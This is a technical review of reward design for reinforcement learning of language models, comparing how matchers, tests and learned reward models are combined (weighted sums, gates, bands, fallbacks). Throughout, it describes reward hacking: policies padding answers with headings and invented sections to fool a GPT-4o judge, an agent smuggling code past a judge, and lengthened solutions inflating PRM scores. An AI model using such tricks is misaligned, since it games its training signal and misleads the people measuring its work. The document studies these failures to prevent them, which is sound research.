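A hybrid accepts an answer if either the matcher or the model accepts it. If the matcher has recall R, and the model accepts a share m of the right answers that the matcher rejects, the hybrid's recall is

R + (1 − R) × m

On the DeepScaleR answers collected by Huang and colleagues, R was 93.5% and m was 50%, so the formula gives 96.8%. The same formula applies to false positives, with the two false positive rates in place of R and m. Precision on these answers fell from 99.5% to 98.6%, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong nearly tripled, from 0.5% to 1.4%.

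That small increase understates the risk in training. A lone "{" always fails the matcher and goes to the model, so its chance of earning a reward is the model's chance of accepting it. The hybrid's matcher protects right answers from the model's false negatives but, unlike a gate, doesn't block the model's false positives.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, had a related weakness. Its verifier uses a language-model judge for some of its checks. During training, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into the text of its actions, and the judge began to accept wrong results. Adding a style check stopped the exploit.

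The gain from a hybrid reward is uncertain even when there is no obvious exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with several kinds of reward. The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | Matcher | Judge alone | Hybrid | Matcher with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
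| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The judge alone did worse than the matcher on all four models, and the hybrid did worse on three. The best results came from a correction that uses the learned verifier only to estimate ρ, the share of right answers that the matcher rejects. Each output the matcher accepts gets a weight of ρ in the update, and each output it rejects gets ρ − 1. If ρ is 0.1, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. A right answer passes 90% of the time, so its average weight is zero, while a wrong answer that always fails gets −0.9 and is discouraged.

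This design should also be harder to exploit, because an output that the learned verifier wrongly accepts can shift the estimate of ρ but still gets a negative weight if the matcher rejects it. But according to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested the correction against a false positive that a policy can exploit.

### A judge exposed by a plain match

A matcher can also serve as an independent measure outside the reward. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), Jinyan Su describes a run that trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference and supplied the reward. At around step 400, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct began to climb steeply from about 30% to about 95%. On SimpleQA, a set of questions outside the training data, the share rose from about 5% to about 95%.

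Su used a plain text match to check a separate sample of 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training. GPT-4o judged 31.3% of them correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. Before training, 8.0% had, so the policy had not learned the facts. It had learned to write headings, bullet points, bold text and invented sections labelled "Key context". When another language model reformatted the original model's answers in a similar style without changing their content, the share that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%.

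The match was crude and could miss a correct paraphrase, or accept a response that mentioned the right name and then gave a different answer. But neither error could plausibly explain so large a gap. Only one of the 16 runs in the project behaved this way, and Su did not see the problem again after switching to a shorter grading prompt.

### The cost of strictness

A matcher that rejects many right answers can leave a policy with little to learn from. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems they chose because verl's math_verify rejected the sampled solutions. Some of those solutions were presumably right answers in unusual forms, and others were wrong. In either case, many groups would contain no accepted answer and so add nothing to training.

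On four benchmarks with easy-to-verify answers, the policy averaged 48.2 before reinforcement learning, 47.4 after training with the matcher as the only reward, and 55.1 after training with the reward model instead. (The text of the paper gives 47.4 as the average on hard-to-verify benchmarks, but the results table gives it for the easy-to-verify ones.) Training with the matcher raised the score on MATH500 from 69.1 to 76.2 but lowered the score on Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, from 39.1 to 28.7.

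On two benchmarks with hard-to-verify answers, graded by GPT-4o, however, the policy trained with the matcher rose from 47.1 to 54.2, slightly above the 53.7 of the policy trained with the reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the matcher on the same kind of problems improved slightly on both sets of benchmarks. Strict matching therefore wasted much of the training data but did not consistently make policies worse. The reward model's score of 55.1 should also be treated with some caution, because long training against that model on these problems ended in the collapse described earlier.

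When Tao and colleagues trained on problems that the matcher could handle, the matcher scored 58.3 on the easy-to-verify benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the reward model. Two learned verifiers scored 58.6 and 58.1, so a more flexible comparison helped very little. On the hard-to-match problems, the same verifiers scored 53.8 and 55.6, well above the matcher's 47.4.

### Strong verifiers for complex answers

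The gap between matchers and learned verifiers can be much larger when every answer is a complex expression. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a set of about 249,000 problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Math-Verify often failed on such answers. For example, it rejected −4in when the reference was −4ni, partly because the two used different LaTeX commands for the imaginary unit i.

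Math-Verify also accepted wrong answers. Aggarwal and colleagues collected cases in which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, and kept the 168 on which two human annotators gave the same verdict. The annotators agreed with o3 in 158 of them. The reported precision and recall imply that Math-Verify had wrongly accepted 88 answers and wrongly rejected 70. These cases show that a matcher's near-perfect precision on short answers does not carry over to complex ones, but they do not give Math-Verify's overall error rates, because the sample contains only disagreements.

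Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three different verifiers. The table gives the average score across benchmarks with complex, multiple-choice and numerical answers. Before this training, the model scored 13.31.

| Verifier supplying the reward | Trained on DeepScaleR (mostly short answers) | Trained on complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| General-verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.93 | 9.54 |
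| GPT-OSS-120B (about 120 billion parameters) | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of verifier made little difference on short answers. On complex ones, training with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong general-purpose model, led to scores more than 15 points higher than training with the matcher, Math-Verify. Scores also improved on tests with fixed answers, so the gain was not due only to lenient grading. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the score rose from 18.09 to 43.56 with GPT-OSS-120B and to 32.29 with Math-Verify.

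The weak learned verifier was worse than the matcher and left the policy performing worse than before training, although it had agreed with the human annotators on 82.7% of the disputed cases. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training. Reward hacking is a likely explanation, because Huang and colleagues found that the same verifier accepted meaningless text as a correct answer 18.1% of the time.

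A strong verifier reduces this risk but still makes errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. A panel of other models rejected 15 to 21% of the criteria that this verifier newly credited in medical answers during training, and 19 to 28% in scientific answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rejected share for medical answers grew from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The share showed no upward trend with GPT-OSS-120B, so many of the rejected credits may have been ordinary errors rather than exploitation.

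## Ways of combining a check with a learned score

GRPO needs one reward per output, so a developer who has both a check and a learned score must combine them. The combining rule determines how far a high learned score can make up for a failed check. It also determines what the policy learns when the check gives every output in a group the same result, whether pass or fail.

In the formulas below, v is the check's result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and s is the learned score. All the rules are applied to the same example, in which a policy writes four programs for one task. Two are correct, with learned scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with learned scores of 0.95 and 0.1. The correct programs pass the tests and the wrong ones fail. Training on the learned score alone would most strongly reinforce the wrong program that scored 0.95.

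### Weighted sums

The simplest rule adds the two numbers, with a weight w between 0 and 1 on the check:

r = w·v + (1 − w)·s

With w = 0.1, the programs receive rewards of 0.28, 0.64, 0.855 and 0.09, so the dangerous program ranks first. With w = 0.5, the rewards are 0.60, 0.80, 0.475 and 0.05, and the dangerous program ranks below both correct programs.

The weight needed to guarantee this order follows from comparing any correct program, with score s₁, to any wrong one, with score s₂. The correct program earns more when w + (1 − w)·s₁ is greater than (1 − w)·s₂, which rearranges to

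s₂ − s₁ < w / (1 − w)

The right-hand side is the largest lead in learned score that the check can outweigh. In the example, the largest lead is 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, so any weight above about 0.43 is enough. If scores always lie between 0 and 1, no lead can exceed 1, so any weight above 0.5 guarantees that every correct program ranks above every wrong one. At exactly 0.5, a wrong program scoring 1 ties with a correct one scoring 0.

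If the learned score is unbounded, no check weight below 1 can guarantee that a response that passes the check ranks above one that fails. A weight of 0.9 outweighs a learned-score lead of up to 9, and a weight of 0.99 outweighs a lead of up to 99, but a larger lead overrides the check. A weight of 1 prevents this but removes the learned score altogether. Reward models usually give unbounded scores, and in the collapse described earlier the mean score rose by more than 35 points. Tao and colleagues compared HERO with weighted sums at check weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and HERO did better than all three. They do not mention rescaling the reward model's scores first. If they used the raw scores, even a weight of 0.9 could let a failing response rank above a passing one.

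The name a project gives its rule is a poor guide to which rule it uses. In *Think Anywhere in Code Generation*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe their reward as "gated", but it is 0.1 times a format check plus 0.9 times a test result. A correctly formatted program that fails its tests still earns 0.1, but would earn 0 under a gate.

### Hard and soft gates

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained models to reason before writing code, with a learned score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning. Their reward is

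r = f + v + v·s

where f is 1 if the output has the required tags, and v is 1 only if the program passes every test. If all four programs in the example have the tags, f adds the same amount to each and has no effect on the advantages. Without it, the rewards are 1.2, 1.6, 0 and 0. The dangerous program gains nothing from its learned score.

Without the separate v term, the gate would use only v·s and give rewards of 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 0. The mean would be 0.2, so the first correct program would get an advantage of zero and the policy would learn nothing from its success. Adding v makes it less likely that a correct program gets no positive advantage, but it can still happen. Suppose six of eight programs pass with a learned score of 1, one passes with 0.1 and one fails. The correct program that scored 0.1 gets a reward of 1.1, which is below the mean of about 1.64, so training makes it less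 probable.

A soft gate lets a partly successful program keep part of its learned score:

r = f + v + p·s

where p is the share of tests passed. If the dangerous program passes eight of ten tests and the other wrong program passes two, they earn 0.76 and 0.02. A failing program always earns less than 1 from the last two terms and a passing one at least 1, so the order is safe.

Fan and colleagues also tried the soft gate and the plain sum f + v + s. Apart from the format term, the plain sum is twice the weighted sum with w = 0.5, so it also never ranks a failing program above a passing one, though the two may tie. Both alternatives did worse than the hard gate in a short comparison. Under the plain sum, the learned score rose almost to its maximum within 50 steps while performance stagnated, so keeping failing programs from outranking passing ones is evidently not enough.

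### Banded scores

A banded score gives passing and failing outputs separate ranges of reward and uses the learned score to rank outputs inside each range. An early version appears in the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, where Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the reward as

r = σ(0.5·s) + (v − 1)

The function σ, also used in the Bradley–Terry formula, maps any reward model score to a value between 0 and 1. A correct answer therefore gets a reward between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer gets one between −1 and 0. In the example, the rewards are about 0.52, 0.57, −0.38 and −0.49.

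The reward bands for correct and wrong answers cannot overlap, but they almost touch at zero. A correct answer with a reward-model score of −10 earns 0.007, and a wrong one with a score of +10 earns −0.007. The check ensures that the correct answer ranks higher, but only by 0.014 in this case.

HERO keeps the bands apart. It first sorts the group's outputs into passes and failures. Within each set, it rescales the learned scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If u is the rescaled score, the reward is

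r = −α + 2α·u for a failing output

r = 1 − β + 2β·u for a passing output

Failures therefore receive rewards between −α and α, and passes receive rewards between 1 − β and 1 + β. Tao and colleagues set both α and β to 0.05 for problems that were easy to verify and to 0.1 for the other training sets. With 0.05, the programs in the example receive 0.95, 1.05, 0.05 and −0.05.

The gap between the bands is 1 − α − β, or 0.9 at the narrower setting. The paper allows α and β to be as large as 1. The bands meet when α + β = 1 and overlap when the sum is greater. If they overlapped, a failure would score above a pass in almost every mixed group, because the rescaling puts the highest-scoring failure at the top of its band and the lowest-scoring pass at the bottom of its band. With α = β = 1, the dangerous program would earn 1 and the first correct program 0. Tao and colleagues used values far too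 small for the bands to overlap.

The rescaling also discards information. Two passing outputs with learned scores of 0.60 and 0.61 end up as far apart as two with 0.2 and 0.9. If only one output passes, the highest and lowest passing scores are the same, so the rescaling puts it at the bottom of its band.

### A fallback for silent groups

A fallback rule uses the check alone whenever its results differ within a group of outputs. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) applies this rule to maths problems with a PRM. If a group contains both correct and wrong solutions, training uses ordinary GRPO with rewards of 1 and 0. If every solution is correct, the group produces no training update. The PRM supplies the reward only if every solution is wrong.

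The PRM's scores do not become a single reward for the whole solution. Step j of solution i receives the sum of the scores from that step to the end:

c(i, j) = s(i, j) + s(i, j + 1) + … + s(i, last step)

The advantage for every token in the step is c(i, j) minus the mean of all such sums in the group, divided by their standard deviation. Summing forward is meant to credit a step for what it leads to as well as for its own apparent quality.

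In the example, two programs pass and two fail, so the fallback stays off. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the learned scores have no effect.

Agrawal and colleagues also mixed the two signals on every problem, adding a weighted check result to the score of each step, but found no consistent gain. If training then sums the steps as above, the total has no upper limit even though each step's score is bounded. With a check weight of 1, a correct solution of five steps with learned scores of 0.9 each totals 9.5, while a wrong solution of twenty steps with the same learned scores totals 18.

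### Correct order, wrong direction

The table shows the reward for each program in the example, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Rule | Correct, 0.2 | Correct, 0.6 | Wrong, 0.95 | Wrong, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | 0.28 (−0.62) | 0.64 (+0.58) | 0.855 (+1.30) | 0.09 (−1.26) |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0.60 (+0.43) | 0.80 (+1.16) | 0.475 (−0.02) | 0.05 (−1.57) |
| Hard gate | 1.2 (+0.70) | 1.6 (+1.26) | 0 (−0.98) | 0 (−0.98) |
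| Soft gate | 1.2 (+0.52) | 1.6 (+1.20) | 0.76 (−0.23) | 0.02 (−1.49) |
| Qwen2.5-Math bands | 0.52 (+0.95) | 0.57 (+1.05) | −0.38 (−0.89) | −0.49 (−1.10) |
| HERO bands, α = β = 0.05 | 0.95 (+0.90) | 1.05 (+1.09) | 0.05 (−0.90) | −0.05 (−1.09) |
| Fallback | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |

All the rules except the first put the programs in the right order, but they give the dangerous program very different advantages. With w = 0.5, its advantage is almost zero, so training barely discourages it. If the program with a score of 0.2 had also been wrong, the same weight would have given the dangerous program an advantage of about +0.39. It would still have ranked below the only correct program, but its reward would have been above the group's mean, so training would have reinforced it. Its advantage would have been −0.58 under the hard gate and −0.43 under HERO.

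This is one reason the plain sum can fail despite its safe order. On hard tasks most outputs fail the check, so the mean is low, and a failed output with a high learned score easily exceeds it.

The Qwen2.5-Math rule has the same weakness when learned scores are extreme. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct and gets 0.5, one wrong answer gets −0.01 because the reward model scores it highly, and the other six get −0.9. The wrong answer that scored −0.01 then has an advantage of about +1.2. HERO's gap between the bands makes this much rarer, though at α = β = 0.1 a wrong output can still get a slightly positive advantage when only one of eight passes. A hard gate that gives every failure the same reward never reinforces a failure in a group that contains both passes and failures.

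### Groups in which every output fails

If each output has probability q of passing, a group of n outputs is all-fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With a 5% chance of passing and eight outputs, about two groups in three are all-fail. Agrawal and colleagues found that, before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no correct solution for 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. After one pass through the training data, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

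Under a hard gate, the learned score gives the policy no training signal in these groups. In ReCode, however, the format term can still differ between outputs, so the policy can still learn to use the tags.

A banded score still ranks the responses that fail the check. With α = 0.05, the best and worst failures are only 0.1 apart, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of the narrow band.

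If all four programs in the example had failed, HERO's formula would give the dangerous program an advantage of +1.44. The advantage would be the same with α = 0.5 or α = 0.001, or with training on the learned score alone. A banded score with this division therefore offers no protection in an all-fail group. Without the division, the dangerous program's advantage would be its reward minus the mean, or about +0.06, compared with about ±0.5 for programs in a mixed group.

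The cancellation is even stronger in small groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 10.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a related result for language-model agents that receive an extra reward for predictions at each step: when every attempt in a group fails, normalisation cancels the coefficient on the extra reward. In experiments that varied this coefficient tenfold, training collapsed at every setting. If a learned score is misleading the policy, reducing its weight would therefore not help in these groups.

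Several changes can restore control:

- **Dropping the division.** Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does this. The band then stays narrow, but other rewards may suffer. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools used the correct format 76% of the time after standard GRPO and never after GRPO without the division.
- **Scaling the advantage after the division.** A factor of 0.1 applied at that point survives, because nothing later cancels it.
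- **Dropping the group.** DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes. With a banded score the rewards in an all-fail group differ, so the filter has to look at the check's results and not at the combined reward.
- **Choosing easier problems.** Yang and colleagues do divide by the standard deviation, but they kept only problems that earlier models had solved in two to five of eight attempts. They sampled 32 answers per problem. For a policy that succeeds a quarter of the time, all 32 fail about once in 10,000 groups.
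- **Grading the failures with a program.** Fan and colleagues tested a reward of −0.3 for a program that fails its tests, −0.6 for one that crashes and −1 for one that does not compile. This gives the policy something to learn from many all-fail groups without a learned score, although the division enlarges these differences too.

### Does HERO divide by the standard deviation?

Tao and colleagues trained with GRPO in the verl library. The standard form of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Their paper describes GRPO without a formula for the advantage and lists no setting for this division, so it is unclear whether HERO's runs used it.

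HERO also multiplies all the rewards in a group by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores, to emphasise difficult problems. The main text gives limits of 0.5 and 2 for this weight, while the appendix gives 0.4 and 3. If the runs used standard GRPO on the rewards as the equation defines them, the weights had no effect, because every output in a group has the same weight and GRPO cancels it when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

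The paper nevertheless reports gains of 1.2 and 3.8 points from the weights. The runs may have omitted the division, or the code may have applied the weights to the advantages, as the paper's phrase "advantage reweighting" suggests. If neither is true, the gains were presumably due to chance.

The paper's explanation of band width raises the same doubt. Tao and colleagues say wider bands suit data with many all-pass or all-fail groups because they add more variation within each group. But with the division, band width has no effect in those groups, so the explanation can be true only if the division is left out.

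If the weights do take effect, a single exploit that scores far above the other outputs in its group would increase the spread of scores, so the group would count for more in the update. In a group where every output fails the check, the check cannot correct the ranking, and the extra weight would make the model learn the exploit faster.

### Groups in which every output passes

Once a policy's outputs pass the check 90% of the time, every output passes in 43% of groups of eight. The table compares how each rule treats these groups and groups where every output fails.

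| Rule | What ranks the outputs if all fail | What ranks the outputs if all pass |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Learned score | Learned score |
| Hard gate | Nothing | Learned score |
| Soft gate | Learned score times share of tests passed | Learned score |
| Banded score | Learned score | Learned score |
| Fallback | Learned score for each step | Nothing |

Fan and colleagues consider the signal in all-pass groups a main advantage of their gate, because the policy can keep improving its reasoning after it has learned to solve a problem. Here too, the division enlarges small differences, so minor errors in the learned score become strong preferences, but only among programs that pass.

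### Where to trust the learned score

In both ReCode and VeriGate, the check takes priority over the learned score. ReCode uses the learned score only for outputs that pass the check, while VeriGate uses it only when no output passes.

Fan and colleagues argue that scores for the reasoning behind failing programs are noisy and easy to exploit, because a policy can make its reasoning look better without fixing the code. They trained their reward model on pairs of reasoning texts that a larger model had deliberately improved or damaged. On 219 manually checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, it scored the sound one higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the score needs a strong check beside it. However, the gate also withholds credit from good reasoning. Fan and colleagues found sound plans that failed because of a small slip such as a missing import.

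Agrawal and colleagues start from the opposite concern, that the check gives no guidance on the hardest problems, where the policy has the most to learn. The check works well when it can distinguish between solutions, so they see no reason to let a PRM interfere there. They also leave all-pass groups alone because the policy has already solved those problems.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report experiments that support part of this argument. They trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded them only for producing it exactly. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned the task after a plateau of 40 steps, while one that produced it about 0.5% of the time never did. They conclude that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach even behaviour that the starting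 model almost never shows. But their dense rewards were unusually reliable. One measured how many edits separated the output from the quotation, and the other gave credit for five known parts of the solution to a single maths problem, a list that a general-purpose PRM does not have.

In the VeriGate paper, Agrawal and colleagues compared PRM scores with final-answer correctness on three problem sets. The two agreed reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less on the harder sets, especially DAPO-MATH. All-fail groups are most common on hard problems, so the fallback uses the PRM where its scores are least reliable.

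As a fallback, the PRM affects a group only when none of its solutions is correct. Habits the model learns on unsolved problems can still spread to other problems, because the same parameters produce all the solutions. The check does not penalize a habit that makes solutions longer without making them wrong.

HERO uses the learned score to rank both the answers that pass the check and those that fail it. Tao and colleagues found that ranking the failures contributed more than ranking the passes. One reason they give to trust the ranking of failures is that some are correct answers that the matcher rejected, and the reward model may score these higher. As support, they measured how often the reward model scored a correct answer above a wrong one in the same group. The rate averaged 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, but 13.7% of groups were close to chance. This measurement only compares passes with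 failures in groups that have both, and HERO already uses the check for that comparison. It does not show that the reward model ranks failures sensibly among themselves, which HERO relies on when every answer in a group fails.

The safer choice depends on how often the check rejects good outputs. If it rarely does, ranking the failures mostly means choosing between wrong answers, and a scoring mistake moves the policy toward a convincing wrong answer. ReCode's choice is less risky in that case because its mistakes only favour one working program over another. A fallback to the learned score is more useful when the check often rejects good outputs, since a group in which every output fails may still contain several correct answers.

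### What VeriGate's invariance proposition covers

Agrawal and colleagues argue that their use of the PRM is also harder to exploit. They prove that the advantages don't change if every summed score c in a group becomes a·c + b, where a is positive and a and b are the same for all steps of all solutions. Subtracting the mean removes b, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a.

The proposition rules out one kind of distortion. If a habit raises all the sums for a problem by the same amount, or multiplies them all by the same factor, it creates no incentive. Three other distortions remain possible.

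An exploit starts as a habit in only some solutions. Perhaps one solution in eight uses a phrase that the PRM scores highly. That solution's sums rise while the others' stay the same, so its advantages rise too. The proposition applies only after the habit has spread to the whole group and changed every sum by the same amount. The habit then no longer raises any solution's advantages, but nothing removes it either.

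A habit may also raise the score of each step by the same amount. The proposition does not cover this case, because it concerns the sums, and a solution with more steps receives the increase more often. Suppose one solution has two steps scoring 0.7 each and another has four steps scoring 0.3 each. Their first steps have sums of 1.4 and 1.2. If every step gains 0.2, the sums become 1.8 and 2.0, and the longer solution overtakes the better one.

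Finally, if step scores are positive, as probabilities are, a policy can increase the sums of earlier steps by adding more steps. The sums also fall with each step, whatever the solution's quality. In a group of identical two-step solutions where each step scores 0.5, the first steps have a sum of 1 and the last steps 0.5, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Training then discourages the last step even though the PRM gave both steps the same score.

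The proposition also gives VeriGate less of an advantage over other uses of a PRM than Agrawal and colleagues suggest. They contrast it with methods that turn the step scores into one reward per solution, such as the lowest score or the product of all scores. But standard GRPO also subtracts the mean of those rewards and divides by their standard deviation. If the reward is the lowest step score, adding the same amount to every step score raises every solution's reward by that amount, and GRPO cancels the change. VeriGate cancels it only if every step has the same number of steps after it. GRPO does not generally cancel the change when the reward is the product of the scores.

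A policy could realistically raise its reward by writing longer solutions. Agrawal and colleagues examined wrong solutions from a policy trained on the product of PRM scores, and found that those with high PRM scores generally had more words and more steps than those with low scores. Summing the scores of later steps does not prevent a policy from gaining reward this way.

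## Experiments that train with and without the check

The clearest way to test a hard check is to train the same policy on the same learned reward with and without it, and compare how much reward hacking occurs in each case. Few studies have done exactly this. Most compare benchmark scores, which reward hacking can affect but which do not measure it.

### What would show less gaming

The most direct evidence that a check reduces reward hacking is a smaller gap between the training reward and a measure not used in training. A second reward model can provide that measure when there is no answer key. It may share the first model's biases, so disagreement between the two is more informative than agreement. People can also read the outputs, which is slow but may expose an exploit that both models miss.

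Higher accuracy alone does not show that a policy is gaming the learned score less. The score can carry information about good solutions, so adding it may raise accuracy even if the policy also exploits it. It can also let the policy learn from groups in which every output gets the same result from the check. A policy can also game the score without losing accuracy, for example by padding correct solutions with phrases that raise the reward model's score.

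A lower learned score is also not enough to show that a gate reduced reward hacking. A gate removes much of the incentive to raise the score, so the score will usually end lower with a gate, whether or not the ungated policy got its higher score by reward hacking.

### Tests plus a score for reasoning

Fan and colleagues come closest to the ideal experiment. In an ablation of ReCode, they trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model for 500 steps with each of three rewards: the plain sum of the test result and the learned score for reasoning, the soft gate, and the hard gate. The hard gate did best on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, and the plain sum did worst.

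In the plain-sum run, the learned score neared its maximum of 1.0 within 50 steps while performance stagnated, a gap that indicates gaming. This happened even though the test result was part of the reward throughout. With the hard gate, the score rose slowly and stayed moderate, and performance kept improving.

The moderate score under the hard gate is harder to interpret, because Fan and colleagues do not specify whether their plot counts a failing program's score as zero. If it does, the average cannot exceed the pass rate. A policy that passed 40% of the time would average at most 0.4, however highly the reward model scored its programs. The difference in performance does not depend on how the plot treats failing programs.

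Another of their measurements helps explain how the score and the performance could diverge so quickly. They had a language model judge the reasoning behind 33,146 programs written by a larger model. It rated the reasoning flawless for 38% of the programs that passed their tests and 34% of those that failed. Because the judge's ratings were so weakly linked to passing the tests, a policy could raise its ratings a great deal without writing many more working programs.

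The main ReCode experiment lasted 1,600 steps. The average score across four coding benchmarks was 50.4 before training, 54.9 after training with the tests and a format reward, and 58.5 after adding the gated learned score. This experiment had no ungated version, so it shows that the learned score is useful when gated, but not that the gate reduced gaming. One sign against gaming is that the ReCode policy's outputs on LiveCodeBench were 23.4% shorter than those of the policy trained without the learned score, so its gains evidently did not come from padding.

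Results in smaller trials went in the same direction. On maths, the average rose from 48.0 with the check alone to 51.5 with the gated score, although MATH500 stayed at 83.0. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 32.5 to 36.1. ReCode scored 25.3, compared with 24.1 for a reward that grades failures by how badly the program fails. The LiveCodeBench percentages fit a test of 166 problems, so the last two gains amount to six and two problems.

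The choice of reward model still mattered with the gate in place. When Fan and colleagues used a general-purpose reward model with the same gate, the policy did worse than it did with the reward model they had trained to judge reasoning.

### A PRM with and without a gate

Agrawal and colleagues ran a similar ablation on maths problems. Their gate is the fallback rule, which uses the PRM only when every solution in a group is wrong. The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, MATH500 and the AMC competition problems.

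| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 71.11 | 39.80 | 15.10 |
| Product of PRM step scores alone | 31.16 | 14.20 | 3.61 |
| Product of PRM step scores, gated | 71.00 | 39.60 | 25.30 |
| Forward sums of PRM step scores alone | 67.70 | 34.00 | 7.23 |
| Forward sums of PRM step scores, gated (VeriGate) | 72.10 | 41.60 | 27.71 |

In VeriGate, adding the gate to the product of step scores raised accuracy on GSM8K by 40 points. But the ungated policy had trained without the check, so adding the gate also made the check the main reward. ReCode's plain sum, by contrast, kept the check and changed only how the scores combined. The VeriGate comparison shows that a PRM alone can do great damage and that this gate limits that damage, but not how well a reasonable ungated mixture of the check and the PRM would have done.

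On GSM8K and MATH500, the gated product did no better than the check alone. The gain was larger on AMC, but the PRM runs' percentages suggest that the test had 83 problems, so VeriGate led the check alone by about ten problems. How the step scores entered the reward also mattered. Without a gate, the forward sums lost only a few points on GSM8K, while the product lost 40.

Agrawal and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence about reward hacking. They trained policies with a PRM from the Qwen family, then scored the policies' solutions with Math-Shepherd, a PRM they had not used in training.

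| Policy | Score from the training PRM | Score from the outside PRM | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of PRM step scores alone | 0.5081 | 0.0331 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.2011 | 0.1424 | 1.6% |

The two PRMs may use their scales differently, so the size of the gap between them is hard to interpret. The reversal in their rankings is more informative. The training PRM scored the ungated policy much higher than VeriGate, and the outside PRM scored it much lower, as one would expect if the ungated policy had learned the training PRM's quirks.

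The ungated policy's solutions may also have scored badly with the outside PRM because they were long. Elsewhere in the paper, Agrawal and colleagues multiply step scores to get a score for the whole solution, and the high-scoring wrong solutions from this kind of policy tended to have more steps. Ten steps scored at 0.71 each multiply to about 0.03, while five steps at 0.68 multiply to about 0.15. If the comparison used products, length alone could explain part of the ungated policy's lower score. The comparison also lacks a row for the policy trained with the check alone, which would show whether VeriGate's solutions had improved or only avoided getting worse.

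The shares of correct answers are low because Agrawal and colleagues studied gaming on problems that an earlier policy had failed on every attempt. VeriGate's solutions scored higher with the outside PRM but were not correct more often. On the same problems, the ungated policy's PRM score rose quickly during training while its correctness stayed almost flat.

The outputs support the diagnosis. Among the ungated policy's wrong solutions, the words most typical of high PRM scores concerned style and structure and had little mathematical content. VeriGate produced far fewer wrong solutions with high PRM scores. At the highest score thresholds, it produced about as few as the policy trained with the check alone.

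### Where the ungated policy lost little

The damage almost disappeared in the 7-billion-parameter runs. With the PRM as the whole reward, the policy scored 61.00 on MATH500, compared with 61.67 for the check alone and 62.33 for VeriGate. On GSM8K, it scored 92.00, and the other two both scored 92.33. The gap on AIME, another competition, was one problem out of 30.

This can't be credited to model size alone, because the training setups also differed. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, while the smaller model's runs did not. LoRA may have kept the policy from changing enough to find or amplify an exploit. The larger model could also write up to 2,048 tokens during training, compared with 512 for the smaller one, so padding was less likely to cut a solution off before it reached its answer.

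The paper doesn't report the larger model's scores before training, so training may have changed it only slightly under any of the rewards. It also doesn't report scores from an outside PRM for these runs, so the larger model may have gamed the PRM used in training without losing accuracy, or it may not have gamed it at all.

The choice of PRM also mattered. When Agrawal and colleagues used Math-Shepherd as the whole reward, apparently with the smaller policy, the trained policy scored 36.20 on MATH500, far above the 14.20 it scored with the Qwen PRM. Yet they describe Math-Shepherd as the weaker PRM. A PRM that judges solutions better can evidently still be easier to exploit.

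Another experiment trained the smaller model only on 2,969 hard problems from MATH. This time, training with the PRM alone worked much better than training with the check alone, with scores of 64.52 against 49.43 on GSM8K and 36.40 against 20.00 on MATH500. The check had almost nothing to reward on these problems, so even a flawed signal was an improvement. VeriGate scored 68.01 on GSM8K and 35.00 on MATH500. Its gate would have let the PRM through for nearly every group, so it differed from the PRM-only policy mostly because of how it used the step scores.

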